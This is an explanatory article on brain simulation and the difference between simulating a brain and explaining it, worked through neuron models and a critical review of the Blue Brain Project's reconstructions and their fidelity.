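# Brain simulation projects and the difference between simulating a brain and explaining it

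## Brain simulation: the basic ideas and the question

Brain simulation uses computers to calculate how a model of a brain, or part of one, changes over time. The model consists of equations for nerve cells and their connections. The computer advances these equations step by step and records what the simulated cells do. Researchers have built such models for the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and small volumes of rodent brain, and have run much cruder ones on a scale approaching that of the human brain.

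Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that many scientists expect brain simulation to provide basic insight into how perception, memory and decision-making arise from circuits of neurons. But a simulation might not provide that insight. Suppose that a computer model of a mouse brain behaved like the original in every test. Its builders would have the real advantage of being able to stop it, rewind it and change any part of it, which no experimenter can do with living tissue. But the model would be as complicated as the brain, and they might still be unable to explain why it does what it does.

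An explanation is an account of why a system behaves as it does, and it must let someone work out what would happen if something were different. Understanding is a person's grasp of such an account, which they show by working out a new case without running the whole model.

Two European projects attempted this. The Blue Brain Project, founded and directed by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university. Funded by the Swiss federal government, it aimed to build the first biologically detailed digital reconstructions and simulations of the mouse brain. Markram also launched the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union funding. Its stated long-term goal was to simulate the human brain. People often confuse the two projects. Jirsa (2021), who led part of the Human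 Brain Project's science, objects to this in *Say What Was Not Said*, arguing that building a brain from the bottom up was Blue Brain's vision, while the Human Brain Project had the much broader purpose of bringing neuroscience and medicine together with technology.

Trained AI systems raise the same question more clearly, because their developers already have an exact, running model and can read every number in it, but often still cannot explain its behaviour.

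### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that takes in electrical signals, combines them and sometimes sends one on. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, the cell body (or soma) adds them up, and a long thin fibre called the axon carries the output away. That output is a spike, or action potential, which is a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts (mV) that lasts one or two milliseconds. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so their number and timing carry the information, not their shape.

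A synapse is the junction between one neuron's axon and another neuron. At the most common kind, an arriving spike releases a chemical into a tiny gap. The chemical opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane, ions (charged atoms) flow through, and the cell's voltage shifts by about 1 mV. This shift makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory. A resting neuron sits at about −65 mV relative to its surroundings, and its voltage must rise by 20 to 30 mV before it fires, so a single input has almost no effect on whether it does. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short time to trigger one.

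The cortex is a thin sheet of neurons folded over the other structures of the brain. Some areas deal mainly with the senses, others with working memory or the control of movement. One cubic millimetre holds more than 10,000 cell bodies and several kilometres of fibre, and a single cortical neuron often connects to more than 10,000 others. This complexity is the starting point of the case for using computers. In *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019), Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, all members of the Human Brain Project, argue that science has a fairly good account of how individual neurons work but a poor one of how networks of them behave, and that nobody will get far in understanding the networks by reasoning in words alone.

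### Simulating one neuron

Einevoll and colleagues separate three things that everyday speech mixes up. The model is the set of equations with all its numbers filled in, the simulator is the software that can execute it, and the simulation is the act of executing it. (Usage varies. Zanichelli and colleagues keep "simulation" for a model that matches only a system's outputs, and speak of "emulation" when the model also reproduces the internal causes. In the wider and more common sense, both are simulations.)

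The simplest useful model neuron is now called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Louis Lapicque proposed it in 1907, nearly half a century before Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their equations for the spike itself (Börgers, *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*). It is a point neuron, which means that it has a single voltage V and no shape.

EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives the equation from a small electrical circuit. The cell membrane is a good insulator, so charge that enters the cell builds up on it as on a capacitor, with capacitance C. The insulation is imperfect, so some charge leaks away through a resistance R. An incoming current I therefore splits into a leak and a part that charges the membrane:

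I = (V − V_rest)/R + C dV/dt

Multiplying by R, and writing τ for the product RC, gives the usual form:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value and the second drives it up. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage changes. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the modeller adds a rule that records a spike and resets V to a lower value whenever V reaches a threshold. Naud and Gerstner justify this shortcut by noting that real neurons fire at around −55 to −50 mV, and that their pulses are all-or-nothing and vary very little.

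A neuron might, for example, have a resting voltage of −70 mV, a threshold of −50 mV, a τ of 20 milliseconds (about twice the typical value) and a steady input for which RI is 25 mV. Without a threshold, the voltage would settle at −45 mV, which is above −50 mV, so the neuron must fire. A computer can find out when by calculating the voltage in steps of one millisecond. In the first step, the voltage rises by 25/20, or 1.25 mV, to −68.75 mV. The leak now offsets a little of the input, so the second step adds only 23.75/20, or about 1.19 mV. The increases keep shrinking, and the voltage crosses the threshold at the 32nd step. The program then records a spike, resets the voltage to −70 mV and continues the calculation.

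A simulation of a million point neurons follows the same routine, and each spike also slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it reaches through synapses. The time steps have to be short. With steps of 20 milliseconds, the same arithmetic raises the voltage from −70 to −45 mV in one step and produces 50 spikes a second, which is purely an artefact of the method.

For this one neuron nobody needs the computer, because the equation has an exact solution under constant input:

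V(t) = V_rest + RI (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The neuron reaches the threshold when 20 = 25 (1 − e^(−t/20)), so e^(−t/20) = 1/5 and t = 20 ln 5, or about 32 milliseconds. If the neuron immediately resets to rest and starts again, it fires about 31 times a second.

Besides saving computing time, the solution shows how the firing rate depends on the input and on τ. With the input left as a symbol, the interval between spikes is τ ln[RI/(RI − 20 mV)]. It follows that the neuron never fires if RI is 20 mV or less, that raising RI from 25 to 30 mV lifts the rate from 31 to about 46 spikes a second, and that doubling τ halves the rate whatever the input. A list of spike times from the step-by-step run shows none of this, and one would have to run the program again for each case and look for the pattern. In a system this simple, the simulation and the explanation come almost together, so they are easy to confuse.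 For thousands of different, interacting neurons there is usually no such expression, and the simulation may be all that anyone has.

### Giving the neuron a shape

A compartment model can represent a signal that fades as it travels along a dendrite, or one that starts far out on a branch, which a point neuron cannot. University of St Andrews' *Compartmental Models* describes how the modeller divides the branching cell into segments so short that the voltage is practically the same throughout each one. Each segment is a leaky circuit like the one above, joined to its neighbours by resistors, so current flows wherever their voltages differ. The modeller then adds ion channels, the pores through which ions cross the membrane. Each type of channel is represented by a battery in series with a resistance that varies with the voltage or with the arrival of a chemical signal. With suitable channels,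 the equations produce spikes without a separate rule for them, as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations did in 1952 for the squid's giant nerve fibre.

Compartment models need a great many numbers. In *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011) modelled a large cell from a deep layer of the rat cortex with about 200 compartments and ten kinds of active ion current. The model had 22 free parameters, which are numbers that modellers adjust until the output fits because they lack direct measurements. Most were the densities of channels in different parts of the cell. According to the St Andrews text, the real problem with compartment models is finding these values, not computing power, because experiments seldom supply them all and guesses quickly go wrong when the values interact.

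More detail does not guarantee more realism either. Einevoll and colleagues note that point neurons reproduce very well the spikes that real cells fire when experimenters inject current into them. Coarser models leave out individual neurons and keep only the average firing rate of each population. The choice of level depends on what researchers want to find out.

### Running, reproducing, predicting and explaining

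Someone who reports that a brain model "works" may mean any of four things, and the word hides large differences between them.

A brain simulation may do no more than run. In 2013 a team from Japan and Germany used the K computer, then among the fastest in the world, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons joined by 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. This was an achievement in computing, but the model could not have been a copy of anyone's brain, because no one has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who consider comprehensive models of the mouse and human brain to be still at the proof-of-concept stage.

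A model reproduces measurements when its output matches recordings, often the same ones its builders used to tune it. Hay and colleagues tuned their model cell to reproduce a particular pattern: a spike at the soma and an input far out on the dendrite, arriving within milliseconds of each other, set off a long calcium spike in the dendrite and a burst of further spikes at the soma. Their search program found 899 different sets of parameter values that gave this result to within two or three standard deviations of the experimental averages. The search succeeded, but the 899 sets cannot all describe the same real cell, and the one the researchers chose as an example fired too slowly when they fed a steady current into its soma. The 2021 critique *How Blue is the Sky?* makes a similar point about Blue Brain's simulations of whole networks. Simulated tissue can pass through a range of activity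 states much like those of real circuits, but this does not validate it as a model of what those states do for the animal.

Prediction is harder because the model has to match data that were not used to build or tune it. Modellers call this kind of comparison validation. Hay and colleagues went on to fit a model to both behaviours, the dendritic burst and the response to steady current, and then tested it on a new stimulus, a train of five brief pulses to the soma. In living cells, such a train sets off a calcium spike in the dendrite only above a critical frequency, which averages around 100 pulses a second. The model's critical frequency was also around 100. But when they put the same parameter values into a model of a cell with a very different branching pattern, it responded wrongly even to a plain current at the soma. Researchers can also use theory to predict a quantity that nobody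 has yet measured. *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation* gives the example of certain human cortical neurons, whose membrane capacitance researchers first inferred by fitting theoretical voltage curves to recordings and later confirmed by direct measurement.

A model can predict very accurately without explaining why things happen. Einevoll and colleagues illustrate this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre and moved the planets on circles within circles. Navigators used its accurate charts for more than 1,500 years, but it explained little about why planets move as they do. Newton's two hypotheses, about how masses attract and how forces change motion, explained the orbits, the tides and the paths of cannonballs.

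Unlike Ptolemy's model, a detailed brain simulation includes the neurons and synapses that cause the brain's activity. But it includes so many causes, all treated alike, that running it does not by itself show which ones matter. This problem can arise even with a single neuron. Tonnelier and Gerstner (2003) remark in *Some Generalizations of Integrate-and-Fire Models* that a complete description of a neuron's microscopic processes does not always make its behaviour clear.

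Getting an explanation from a model takes further work. One of Hay and colleagues' models failed to carry spikes from the soma back into the dendrite. They compared its parameters with those of the models that succeeded and found, among other differences, that its dendrite had too low a density of sodium channels. When they lowered the density in a working model to the same value, it failed in the same way. This showed why the first model had failed and what would have prevented it, which the voltage traces alone had not shown.

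Advocates of simulation like to quote a sentence that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Einevoll and colleagues take it to mean that understanding will stay limited until someone builds mechanistic models that mimic real brains. Simulators disagree about whether building such models is also sufficient for understanding. Einevoll and colleagues treat every fully specified model as one candidate hypothesis among many, and they reject the idea that collecting data and putting them into a large simulator will by itself yield understanding. Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, hold that a dense digital reconstruction that agrees with the data "in itself forms a unifying theory of brain structure and function". They argue that because nobody can measure every cell and connection, the builders have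 to find principles for how neurons grow, where their channels lie and which cells connect. If those principles fill the gaps correctly, they are themselves knowledge about the brain.

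## Building from the parts up: how Blue Brain made its models

Fan and Markram's view that a dense reconstruction is itself a theory goes back to the plan for Blue Brain. EPFL's Brain Mind Institute and IBM launched the project on 1 July 2005, using one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. In the founding article, *The Blue Brain Project*, Markram (2006) wrote that the project would build biologically accurate simulations of mammalian brains, and that its eventual goal was to study how biological intelligence emerges.

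### The founding idea

Markram starts from the levels of organisation in living things. Atoms combine into molecules with properties that no atom has, and proteins combine into cells that are quite unlike proteins. He argues that studying the lower level alone is not enough to understand the higher one, and so "understanding the emergent properties of the brain requires the assembly of its components". Emergent properties are those that a whole has but its separate parts lack. Blue Brain therefore set out to measure the parts, find the rules by which they fit together, assemble them in a computer and see what the assembly did.

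Blue Brain's models were to be built only from measured parts, without being designed to perform a particular function. Markram objected to networks of point neurons because there are always many ways to engineer a given function, so a network that performs it may work quite differently from the brain. If a model built from measured parts behaved like cortex, nobody would have designed it to do so. Markram also thought that construction could begin before the data were complete, because trying to build the model would show experimenters what to measure next.

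Blue Brain first set out to model a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre across and one and a half millimetres high, with about 10,000 neurons. Markram's laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of cortical neurons, mainly in the somatosensory cortex (the area that handles touch) of two-week-old rats, the age at which the tissue is easiest to see under the microscope. Markram considered using mice, for which more molecular tools exist, but decided against it because their neurons are too small for the detailed recordings from dendrites that such models need.

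A first version of the column was already running in 2006. Markram expected an accurate one within two years and a cellular-level model of an entire brain in about ten, though he said he could be off by a decade or two. He estimated that simulating a human brain in the same detail would take about a million times more computing power, and that better software and specialised chips could supply much of the increase.

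He was bolder in public. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a TED talk, Markram (2009) said the mission was to build a detailed, realistic model of the human brain, and he presented the work on rodent tissue as the proof of concept. He compared the task to cataloguing a piece of rainforest by counting the trees and recording their shapes and positions. Modelling neurons also requires discovering the "rules of connectivity", because they do not connect with just any neighbour. "We can do it within 10 years," he said at the end, and offered to send a hologram to address the conference if the project succeeded. Three years later, a summary printed with an article by Markram (2012) in *Scientific American* said that by 2020 digital brains might represent a single brain cell "or even the whole brain".

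No such model of a human brain existed in 2019, and none exists now. That year, Blue Brain published a draft of the wiring rules for the mouse neocortex. By 2022, the project's aim was to reconstruct and simulate the mouse brain, according to a booklet it issued in French (Blue Brain Project, 2022).

### From brain slices to a running model

Blue Brain's method changed much less than its aim. Most of the steps in Markram's 2006 article reappear in the project's last large model, which has 4.2 million neurons and covers eight subregions of the somatosensory cortex of a juvenile rat, but leaves out the region that serves the whiskers. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's structure, and its companion paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part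 II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), describes its electrical activity. Both papers appeared in final form in January 2026, a year after the project closed, but the model and the first drafts had been public since 2023.

Construction starts with the shapes of neurons. Researchers stain a cell and trace its branches into a three-dimensional digital tree. The 2026 model uses 1,017 of these reconstructions. All but 58 come from cells in slices of brain tissue. Slicing cuts off some branches, and a program repairs the damage imperfectly. Reimann and colleagues found that this method reproduces dendrites faithfully, but that axons reconstructed from slices are unreliable beyond about a millimetre from the cell body. They sorted the shapes into 60 types, 18 excitatory and 42 inhibitory. The model has about 4,000 times as many neurons as reconstructions, so each model neuron is either a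 copy of a traced cell or a slightly altered version of one.

The builders next give each shape its electrical behaviour. They turn each cell into a compartment model whose channel densities are free parameters, and use an evolutionary algorithm to search for values that work. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of densities, simulates the cell with each set, and scores the results by how far they differ from laboratory recordings in features such as firing rate, spike width and the cell's electrical resistance. It then combines and slightly alters the best sets to produce a new generation, and repeats the process until the match is good enough.

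Isbister and colleagues ran this search for only a subset of the neurons. They distinguished 11 electrical types, such as cells that fire steadily and cells that stutter, and reused the densities found for one neuron in others of the same electrical type. For excitatory neurons, they did this only within the same cortical layer. This was risky because Hay and colleagues had found that densities fitted to one branching shape could fail badly in another. As a safeguard, they simulated each resulting neuron and discarded any whose features lay, on average, more than two standard deviations from the experimental mean. Combining shapes with electrical types in the proportions seen in experiments gave 208 kinds of neuron.

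Reimann and colleagues then placed the neurons using a digital atlas that divides the rat's cortex into small cubes and records the distance and direction from each cube to the brain's surface. They used published cell counts to set how many neurons of each type belong at each depth. For each position, the program picks a reconstruction whose branches will reach the correct layers, turns it to face the surface and rotates it randomly about its long axis. The atlas matters because real cortex is curved and varies in thickness, which affects which neuron shapes fit and therefore which connections form.

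With millions of branching trees packed into the same volume, axons pass close to dendrites in far more places than there are synapses in real tissue. Each of these places is a possible synapse, so the builders need a rule for choosing among them. In the first column, the program shifted and turned the neurons until the number of contacts matched experimental statistics. Later models leave the neurons where they are and keep only some of the contacts, chosen to match measurements of how many boutons (the swellings where an axon forms synapses) there are on a given length of axon and how many synapses one neuron typically makes on another.

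This rule does not include preferences between kinds of cell, but comparison with electron microscope images showed that closeness alone does not predict the connections of some inhibitory neurons. Reimann and colleagues therefore also released a version of the wiring with extra targeting rules for those cells. The axons from slices are too short to connect subregions, so a second algorithm adds these connections using data on how strongly one region projects to another and in which layers the fibres end.

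Every synapse also needs a strength and a behaviour over time. The best evidence comes from paired recordings, in which an experimenter makes one neuron fire and measures the response in a second neuron connected to it. These experiments are slow, and laboratories have measured only a small share of the 3,600 ordered pairings that 60 shape types allow. The builders fill the gaps with values from similar pairings that have been measured. Reimann and colleagues report that their model also uses adult data in place of missing juvenile data, measurements from one area of the cortex in place of those from its neighbours, and mouse data in place of rat data, although Markram had rejected the mouse as a starting point.

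Each model synapse holds a stock of vesicles, which are small packets of chemical. An arriving spike releases some of them at random, with a probability that depends on the calcium concentration outside the cell. Rapid firing can run the stock down, which weakens the next response. Isbister and colleagues set the strength of each synapse so that the simulated voltage shifts match the recorded ones.

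At this point the model's neurons are connected but barely fire, because most of the axons from the rest of the brain are missing. Each neuron receives on average about 3,100 synapses from others in the model. Isbister and colleagues replaced the missing excitatory input with a randomly fluctuating conductance at each cell body, which approximates the combined effect of many distant synapses. Nine parameters set the strength of this input in nine populations, divided by layer and by whether the cells are excitatory or inhibitory, and a tenth sets how noisy it is. The researchers adjusted all ten until the populations fired at suitable rates, judged by recordings from living animals.

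They call these ten the only free parameters behind the network's activity, which is true in a restricted sense. Their rule is that a number fixed at one level is never changed at a higher one, so nobody may adjust the strength of a synapse to slow down a network that fires too fast. This removes the easiest way of forcing a large model to look right. But the channel densities were also free parameters when the evolutionary algorithm fitted them to single cells. And the average firing rates depend on input that the researchers tuned to produce them, so, contrary to the founding idea, they did not simply emerge from the assembled parts. The rest of the activity, such as its timing and the way it spreads, can count as emergent.

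The last step is to run the model. The computer advances the voltage of every compartment in short steps, as in the single neuron described earlier, and delivers each spike to its synapses after a delay that depends on the length of the axon. Blue Brain used a supercomputer version of NEURON, a widely used program for compartment models. In 2006 the team placed one neuron on each of Blue Gene's processors, so messages between processors represented spikes travelling along axons. Researchers can stimulate the model, record from any part of it or remove cells, much as they would in a laboratory.

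### The main models

Blue Brain first published its method in full ten years after the project's launch. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015) presented a "first-draft" reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat somatosensory cortex. It had about 31,000 neurons of 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and electrical behaviour. The neurons formed about 8 million connections with about 37 million synapses, an average of between four and five synapses per connected pair.

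The 2026 model is about 140 times larger. It has 9.1 billion local synapses and 4.1 billion between more distant parts of the modelled area, a total of 13.2 billion. (The anatomy paper gives 14.2 billion because it also counts synapses from fibres entering from outside.) According to Isbister and colleagues, it was the first detailed cortical model with connections between regions to produce activity resembling that of a living animal, both spontaneously and in response to stimuli.

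The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* records two other models that help show how close the project came to modelling a mouse brain. One is a detailed, working model of part of the mouse thalamus, the structure that relays signals from the senses to the cortex. The other, from 2019, is a model of the wiring of the mouse neocortex. The researchers combined two large datasets into a set of statistical rules, from which a program can generate any number of different wirings with the same overall pattern. The project described this model as the basis for future simulations.

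| Year | Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Rat somatosensory cortex, 0.29 mm³ | about 31,000 | about 37 million | Simulated |
| 2019 | Mouse neocortex | 10 million | 88 billion | Wiring only |
| 2023 | Part of mouse thalamus | 14,000 | 6 million | Simulated |
| 2026 | Rat somatosensory cortex, eight subregions | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | Simulated |

### The end of the project

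Blue Brain closed in December 2024, after costing about 300 million Swiss francs and employing more than 350 people. Its closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, defines "mission accomplished" as having overcome most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains.

That is a claim about tools, and a fairly well supported one. The project had promised in 2006 to study how intelligence emerges, and nothing in the definition corresponds to that. The statement lists achievements under four headings, of which three concern databases, modelling algorithms and supercomputer software. The fourth is neuroscience, but the entries under it are strategies for doing research, such as checking the accuracy of existing data, predicting missing data and imitating laboratory experiments. It names no discovery about how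 the brain works. (The project's papers do report findings made with the models, which a later section takes up.)

By its own count, the Blue Brain Project produced over 18 million lines of code and around 300 papers. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) also lists more than 5,000 reconstructed neurons, over 100,000 electrical recordings and a petabyte of data. The team put these neurons, recordings and data into an online platform, which it previewed at a conference that October. The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, has continued the work since 2025. It offers "virtual labs" in which researchers can build and simulate brain tissue without a supercomputing team of their own.

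### Whether a whole mouse brain ever ran

Blue Brain simulated a whole mouse brain, but with point neurons. No publication on its own list of milestones reports a whole-brain mouse simulation that used the detailed neurons the project was known for.

Its public statements blur this difference. The project's closing page lists "the whole mouse brain" among the things its algorithms can simulate. The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* display 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses "modeled" side by side, which a reader could easily take for the size of one model. The figures almost certainly come from different models. Seventy million is roughly the number of neurons in a mouse's brain, while 88 billion is the synapse count of the 2019 wiring model, which covers only the neocortex and has 10 million neurons.

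Two doctoral students built the point-neuron brain. Erö (2018), in *Data-driven reconstruction of a point neuron mouse brain*, assigned positions and types to the cells from images of stained brain tissue, mapped their connections and simulated the result. Rodarie (2022), in *Data-driven whole mouse brain modeling for multi-scale simulations*, added more types of inhibitory neuron and better data on short-range connections, and compared the new version with the old one in three benchmark experiments. Rodarie used images of gene activity to estimate the density of inhibitory neurons in regions where nobody had counted them. The thesis also describes a simulated mouse skeleton with muscles that the brain model could drive, ultimately to repeat behavioural experiments in a virtual world.

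The project had assembled many of the pieces for the detailed version. *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* groups the project's publications under 14 headings, including an atlas of the cells in every region of the mouse brain and methods for growing dendrites mathematically from a few examples. The only title there about running models of that scale is a 2017 conference paper about point neurons. The closing statement describes detailed models for "most parts" of the mouse brain and simplified ones for less well-known areas. It adds that the models capture average information and are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain".

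Long axons were the hardest missing piece. A local axon in the mouse cortex has about 20 millimetres of branches, but one that crosses the brain can have up to 400, and slices cannot preserve it. *Generating brain-wide connectome using synthetic axonal morphologies* (Petkantchin, Berchet and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to grow such axons by computer. The team took 1,472 axons that researchers had traced through whole brains and grouped them by the regions where they end. For each new neuron, their program draws a set of destinations from the appropriate group, routes an axon to them, preferably along known fibre tracts, and adds fine branches at the ends. In their largest demonstration, they placed 54,401 neurons in the mouse cortex, about 1% of the real density, and gave 21,680 of them long axons.

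They published this in July 2025, seven months after the project ended, and called it a step "toward full-brain simulations", which suggests that nobody had yet simulated a whole brain in detail. A different group came closest that autumn. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how researchers in Japan and the United States used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the entire mouse cortex, with 9 million compartment-model neurons and 26 billion synapses. The cortex holds only a minority of a mouse's neurons, so this was not a whole brain either.

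The distinction matters by the project's own standard. In 2006, Markram accepted that point neurons were a powerful exploratory tool, but argued that their lack of biological realism severely limited what anyone could conclude from them about the brain. He also thought that a point-neuron model of the entire neocortex was already feasible with existing computers.

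## What it means for a brain model to be faithful

Markram complained that point neurons lack biological realism. But realism, or fidelity, covers at least four different things, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

A model has fidelity of parts if its neurons and synapses, tested one at a time, respond as real ones do. It has fidelity of wiring if the right kinds of cell connect, in the right numbers and at the right places on their branches. It has fidelity of activity if its cells, running together, fire at the rates and in the patterns that experimenters record in living animals. It has fidelity of function if this activity does the same job as in the animal, such as telling a rough surface from a smooth one.

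A brain model can be faithful in one respect but not in others. Someone could build perfectly accurate neurons and then connect them at random. The same wiring diagram can connect detailed neurons or point neurons. A program that plays back recorded spikes reproduces the activity exactly without containing any neurons or synapses. A computer attached to a touch sensor can sort rough surfaces from smooth ones by a method unrelated to cortex.

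Blue Brain's last large model, of rat somatosensory cortex, is a good one to examine on each count because the journal *eLife* published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies with the two papers.

### Neurons and synapses

The model matches the brain best in its individual parts. Isbister and colleagues measured how much a single spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage in 27 kinds of simulated connection, and compared the averages with laboratory measurements. The correlation was 0.99, where 1 would mean the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones. The model did less well on how much the response varies from one spike to the next. Across ten kinds of connection, the correlation was 0.63, so the measured values account for only about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in the simulated ones.

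The figure of 0.99 shows only that the researchers succeeded in fitting the model to the data. To set the strength of a connection, they picked 50 pairs of model neurons at random, made one neuron in each pair fire, and recorded the response in the other, 35 times per pair. They then adjusted two numbers, the size of the conductance that a spike opens and the number of vesicles ready for release, to match the average response and its variability to the laboratory data. Because paired recordings are scarce, they used the same data again for the comparison, so this is not validation in the sense defined earlier. The 0.63 is more informative, because the researchers adjusted the model to match the variability too and only partly succeeded. One likely reason is that a connection cannot have fewer than one vesicle ready, and the adjustment sometimes reached that limit.

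The model has no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and no gap junctions, which join certain neurons electrically. It also gives all its pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, the same electrical type, although studies of gene activity distinguish about ten types of excitatory cell in layer 5 alone. Isbister and colleagues reply that they know of no way to get the different firing patterns from generic ion channels. Modellers usually adjust the channels' behaviour until the pattern is right, but that would break the team's rule against readjusting a number once it is fixed.

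They departed from that rule at least once, though the exception is small in such a large model. They had no measurement of synaptic strength for the fibres that run from the thalamus to excitatory cells in layer 5. Elsewhere they filled such gaps with the average of similar connections, but here they chose the larger of two candidate values because of the firing rates that the network produced at a later stage. The rule is meant to prevent this kind of adjustment.

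### Connections

The builders had no wiring diagram of this tissue to copy, so the model's wiring can at best be right statistically. The simplest statistic is the connection probability, the chance that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another type. In the model, these probabilities follow from where the branches run and from the rule for choosing among the points of contact. Comparing them with data is a real test because Reimann and colleagues did not set them. The team sampled 1,000 pairs of neurons at a time, imitating the laboratory procedure, and compared the results with values from 124 published sources.

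One of Reimann and colleagues' reviewers found that the model disagreed with the data in about half of the cases compared. The reviewer called this concerning, because other studies of cortical activity already rely on the model, but added that getting half the connection types right showed that the method partly worked.

The paper's defence is that the measurements themselves vary widely. For connections from excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3 to one common class of inhibitory cell, published probabilities run from zero to 88%. Restricting the sources to rats, or to animals of the model's age, still leaves ranges of up to 51% and 54%. Where the model falls outside the published range, there are usually only one or two sources to compare it with. This is a fair point, but it weakens the successes as much as the failures. Landing somewhere between zero and 88% is not much of a test, and almost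 any model will miss a "range" that consists of a single value, so these comparisons leave the wiring largely untested.

Electron microscopy allows a sharper comparison because it shows individual synapses. Researchers who used it to map a piece of mouse visual cortex sorted the inhibitory neurons into four classes according to where they place their synapses. Reimann and colleagues examined a similar volume of their model, which contained 173 inhibitory neurons, compared with 163 in the real tissue. In the model, only the class that contacts the outer parts of dendrites placed its synapses correctly. The other three did not show the preferences that define them. To reproduce the class that contacts cell bodies and the dendrites close to them, the program had to discard 97% of the candidate synapses that lay anywhere else. When rewired with rules this strong, the model matched the mouse data.

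Even so, the team kept the original wiring as its standard instead of the rewired version, because the mouse data contradict the rat data on how many synapses one neuron makes on another.

### Borrowed measurements

The builders borrowed data across species, ages and areas of the cortex, and their reviewers questioned several of the conversions. One reviewer objected that the team derived the shape of the young rat's cortex by shrinking an adult's. The reviewer was also surprised that they transferred data from mouse to rat with a uniform stretch, a method that researchers who scan human brains find too crude even for matching two people. The same reviewer pointed out that the model gives every subregion the same relative layer thicknesses, although these can vary a good deal across the cortex.

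Reimann and colleagues accepted the last point. They replied that data on layer thickness in this part of the cortex are sparse, and cited a comparison of two neighbouring regions that found almost no difference in the relative thickness of the deepest layer but a difference of a third in the top one. They left the correction to a future version because several published studies already use the current one.

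Isbister and colleagues defend mixing data in general on the grounds that everyone does it, including all 19 models of rodent microcircuits in a recent review. They would regard a model built from a single species as a great advance, but do not think it necessary for studying mechanisms that rats and mice share. That seems right for broad mechanisms but less convincing for exact numbers. Mixing also makes errors hard to trace, because when the model departs from a recording, the cause may be a wrong rule about how cortex is built or merely a measurement from the wrong animal. Isbister and colleagues concede that they cannot always predict the effects of mixing.

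The recordings used to test the model also came from elsewhere. Most show how the cortex responds when something moves a whisker, but the model leaves out the whisker region of the somatosensory cortex. When a reviewer raised this, Isbister and colleagues agreed it was a weakness. They said they knew of no comparable recordings from the regions they had modelled, and that the whisker region is unusually well studied.

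### Activity

The neurons and synapses had passed their individual tests, but Isbister and colleagues' first simulations of the assembled model "produced no activity" because it lacked most of the input from the rest of the brain. Axons fill only 2 to 11% of the model's volume, compared with 17 to 24% of real tissue. The team estimated that neurons in the full model are missing about two synapses for every one they have. In the smaller piece that the team used for most of its tests, a central column and the six around it, neurons are missing about seven synapses for every one they have.

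The ten free parameters of the artificial input that makes up for the missing synapses were delicate to tune. When the researchers gave all neurons the same input, either some populations became highly active while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts. The amount of input each population needed in their solution correlated strongly with a separate estimate of how many synapses it was missing, which supports the solution.

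Tuning a model's firing rates requires knowing the real rates, which recordings don't reliably give. An extracellular electrode picks up spikes from the cells around it, and software sorts them by neuron. This method detects large and busy cells most easily and misses cells that stay silent, so the average rate comes out too high. In the whisker region, extracellular electrodes have given rates of 0.8 to 1.5 spikes a second, while recordings from individually selected cells gave 0.05 to 0.15. Isbister and colleagues therefore tuned their seven-column piece to ten different targets, from 10% to 100% of the recorded rates.

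They then simulated the flick of a whisker. They activated between 5 and 15% of the fibres that enter the central column from the thalamus, with spike times based on recordings from living animals, and checked whether each layer responded after the right delay and died down at the right speed. Of the 72 combinations of settings they tried, 21 passed. These had low background rates, mostly between 10 and 50% of the recorded rates. For later experiments on this piece, they chose one of the 21, with a target of 30%.

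A reviewer doubted the paper's claim to have reproduced many experiments with one set of parameters, because the researchers had varied the overall level of stimulation and the results depended on it. In the reviewer's reading, settings near 100% gave more realistic firing rates in some cases, but settings of 30% and perhaps above tended to produce synchronized bursts that "could be called epileptic-like". The reviewer also complained that most of the graphs showed rescaled values, so readers could not judge the raw activity.

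Isbister and colleagues replied that the 30% target reflects their estimate of how much electrodes exaggerate firing rates, rather than a shortfall. An older estimate had put the true rates at 10 to 30% of the recorded ones. The team also got about 30% when they placed virtual electrodes in their own model and sorted the spikes with the usual software. In addition, they added plots of the raw spikes.

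The argument about electrodes is sound, and the recordings from single cells support it independently. The virtual electrodes are weaker evidence, since they are part of the model whose rates are in question. But if the true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the recorded value to the full value, a model can hardly fail on firing rates, so the case for its realism has to rest on the timing of its responses and on other experiments.

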